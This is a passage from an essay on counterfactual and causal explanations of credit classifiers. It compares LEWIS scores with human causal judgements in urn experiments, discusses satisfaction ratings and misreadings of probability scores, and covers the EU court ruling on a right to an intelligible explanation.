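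Icard and colleagues also compared their formula with existing measures, including Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is LEWIS's joint score. In these stories, that measure doesn't depend on how common the cause is, so it predicts none of the effects in the four rows. Pearl didn't design it to predict what people say, and an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision may be better off with a score that normality doesn't affect. But Galhotra and colleagues recommend contrastive counterfactuals partly because theories of how people select explanations rely on them. People seem to think in counterfactuals but to weigh them differently from LEWIS.

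### Drawing balls from urns

*Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) offers a rival theory, in which people imagine alternatives that are likely but close to what happened, and pick out the event most strongly correlated with the outcome across those alternatives. In the simplest cases, the two theories predict the same effects of normality, so Quillien and Lucas designed games in which the predictions differ.

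In the first game, a player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins if at least three are coloured. Coloured balls make up 10% of the balls in two of the urns and 90% in the other two. The 37 participants included in the analysis played ten rounds themselves, then saw someone else draw four coloured balls. They rated from 1 to 9 how far that player had won because of each draw. Since three coloured balls would have been enough, no single draw was necessary. Icard and colleagues' formula therefore predicts higher ratings for the likely draws, but participants gave higher ratings to the unlikely ones.

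Two larger, preregistered studies used three urns, with 5%, 50% and 95% chances of yielding a coloured ball, and players needed at least two coloured balls to win. When all three draws succeeded, people rated the 50% draw highest, 1.0 points above the 5% draw and 1.4 above the 95% draw (about 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations of the within-person differences). When only the 95% draw failed, people rated the 5% draw 1.3 points above the 50% draw (about 0.4 standard deviations). The theory of Quillien and Lucas predicts this switch because it holds that the failed draw makes people imagine other rounds in which it also fails, and in those rounds the player needs both remaining draws to win.

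LEWIS's joint score does surprisingly well on these games. It follows directly from the rules, as the probability that the player would win with a coloured ball from that urn and lose with a black one:

| Game | Chance of a coloured ball | Joint score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four urns, all draws succeed | 10% | 0.75 | 6.45 |
| Four urns, all draws succeed | 90% | 0.16 | 5.35 |
| Three urns, all draws succeed | 5% | 0.50 | 5.52 |
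| Three urns, all draws succeed | 50% | 0.91 | 6.52 |
| Three urns, all draws succeed | 95% | 0.50 | 5.12 |
| Three urns, the 95% draw fails | 5% | 0.50 | 7.65 |
| Three urns, the 95% draw fails | 50% | 0.05 | 6.36 |

In each game, people gave the highest rating to the draw with the highest joint score. In the second game, the 5% and 95% draws have equal scores, and the difference between their ratings was not statistically significant.

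But this agreement depends on the choice of context. The context for the last game's scores includes the failed draw but not the successful ones. With an empty context, the 50% draw would rank first and the scores would not reproduce the switch. With every other draw in the context, as in a fully local score, all the draws in the first two games would score 0, and both successful draws in the third would score 1. Participants clearly didn't think that the draws in the first two games had no influence. Refused applicants with two faults, whose single-attribute scores are all 0, might find their scores just as strange.

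### Satisfaction and prediction

People may still learn little about a classifier from an explanation that matches their idea of a cause. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses CounterEval, a dataset in which 206 people each rated 30 counterfactual scenarios. Most scenarios came from programs that generate counterfactuals for datasets such as Adult, and the researchers altered some to widen the range of quality. Participants rated overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, fairness, complexity and understandability, mostly on a scale from 1 to 6. The analysis excludes ten people who failed several checks, such as an attention check.

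These ratings could help designers avoid explanations that people find confusing or absurd. But all eight are opinions, including understandability, which measures how well people feel they have understood. Someone could give an explanation the highest ratings for satisfaction and trust and then wrongly predict the classifier's next decision. High trust would also be a bad result if the explanation was false.

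Amgoud and Cooper compare types of counterfactual explanation by whether one always exists, how long it is, how many a person has to read, and how well they distinguish between cases. They conclude that "necessary reasons", when they exist, suit human preferences better than "sufficient reasons". They base this on earlier research showing that people generally prefer short explanations. This gives reason to expect people to be more satisfied with necessary reasons, but it doesn't measure how much people learn from them.

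To measure understanding, researchers can give one group counterfactual explanations, another group causal explanations and a third group none, and then ask everyone to predict further decisions. They need the third group because people can score well by guessing. At the second lender, for example, someone who always predicted a refusal would be right 67% of the time.

The choice of new cases also matters. Suppose the second lender refuses an applicant with high savings and a bad credit history. The causal explanation is "The lender refused you because your credit history is bad", and the counterfactual one is "The lender would have approved you if your credit history had been good". These support different predictions:

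| New applicant | Actual decision | Causal explanation | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low savings, bad history | Refuse | Suggests a refusal | Leaves it open |
| High savings, good history | Approve | Leaves it open | Implies approval |
| Low savings, good history | Refuse | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

Researchers could make either explanation look better by using more cases of the kind it covers. A fair test would include all three kinds of case and report accuracy for each. It would also report satisfaction separately from accuracy, since the explanation people prefer may not be the one that leads to better predictions.

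### What does 53% mean to a reader?

LEWIS adds a difficulty by giving a probability. Irrfan's necessity score of 53% for credit history means that an estimated 53% of approved applicants like him would have been refused with a worse history. A reader could easily mistake it for the refusal rate among everyone with a worse history, or for credit history's share of the responsibility for the decision.

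Both readings would be wrong at the second lender. The necessity score of a stable job is 62.5%, but the lender refuses 82% of applicants without one. The scores can't be shares of responsibility either, because the scores for job, savings and history add up to 262.5%.

No experiment on LEWIS shows how often people make these mistakes, but Quillien and Lucas happened to collect some related evidence. After the games with three urns, they asked participants how many coloured balls a player would get on average in 20 draws from each urn, putting the ball back each time. The urns held 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls out of 20, so the correct answers were 1, 10 and 19. Quillien and Lucas also accepted 0 for the first urn, 9 or 11 for the second, and 20 for the third. Even so, 84 of 275 participants (31%) in one study and 70 of 267 (26%) in the other got at least one answer wrong. These participants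 had already passed questions about the rules and played ten rounds.

More than a quarter of the participants in Quillien and Lucas's study failed a question about simple probabilities, though some may have been careless or misread it. A necessity score is harder to understand than a simple probability, because the reader has to keep track of a restricted group and imagine a change to it. But the average causal ratings hardly moved when Quillien and Lucas included the participants who had failed. In the game where all three draws succeeded, for instance, the rating of the 50% draw went from 6.52 to 6.57. People may therefore be able to use a ranking of causes even if they would misread the percentages attached to it.

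Stating the score as a count would at least make clear which group it describes: "Of 240 approved applicants with stable jobs, 150 would have been refused without those jobs." Researchers could show some people this sentence and others the percentage, then ask everyone how many of the 240 would have been refused. Anyone who confused the score with the refusal rate among people without stable jobs would answer about 197 instead of 150.

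### The right to an explanation

Intelligibility is also a legal requirement in the EU. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles her to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that the Austrian court handling her case "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Counterfactual information is therefore an acceptable way to meet the duty but not a required one, and the Court didn't ask for probabilities or a causal model. Changing a person's data and rerunning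 the classifier fits the Court's wording more closely than a LEWIS score does. The case also shows that a clear explanation is of little use if it is false. According to the Austrian court, the information the woman received showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.
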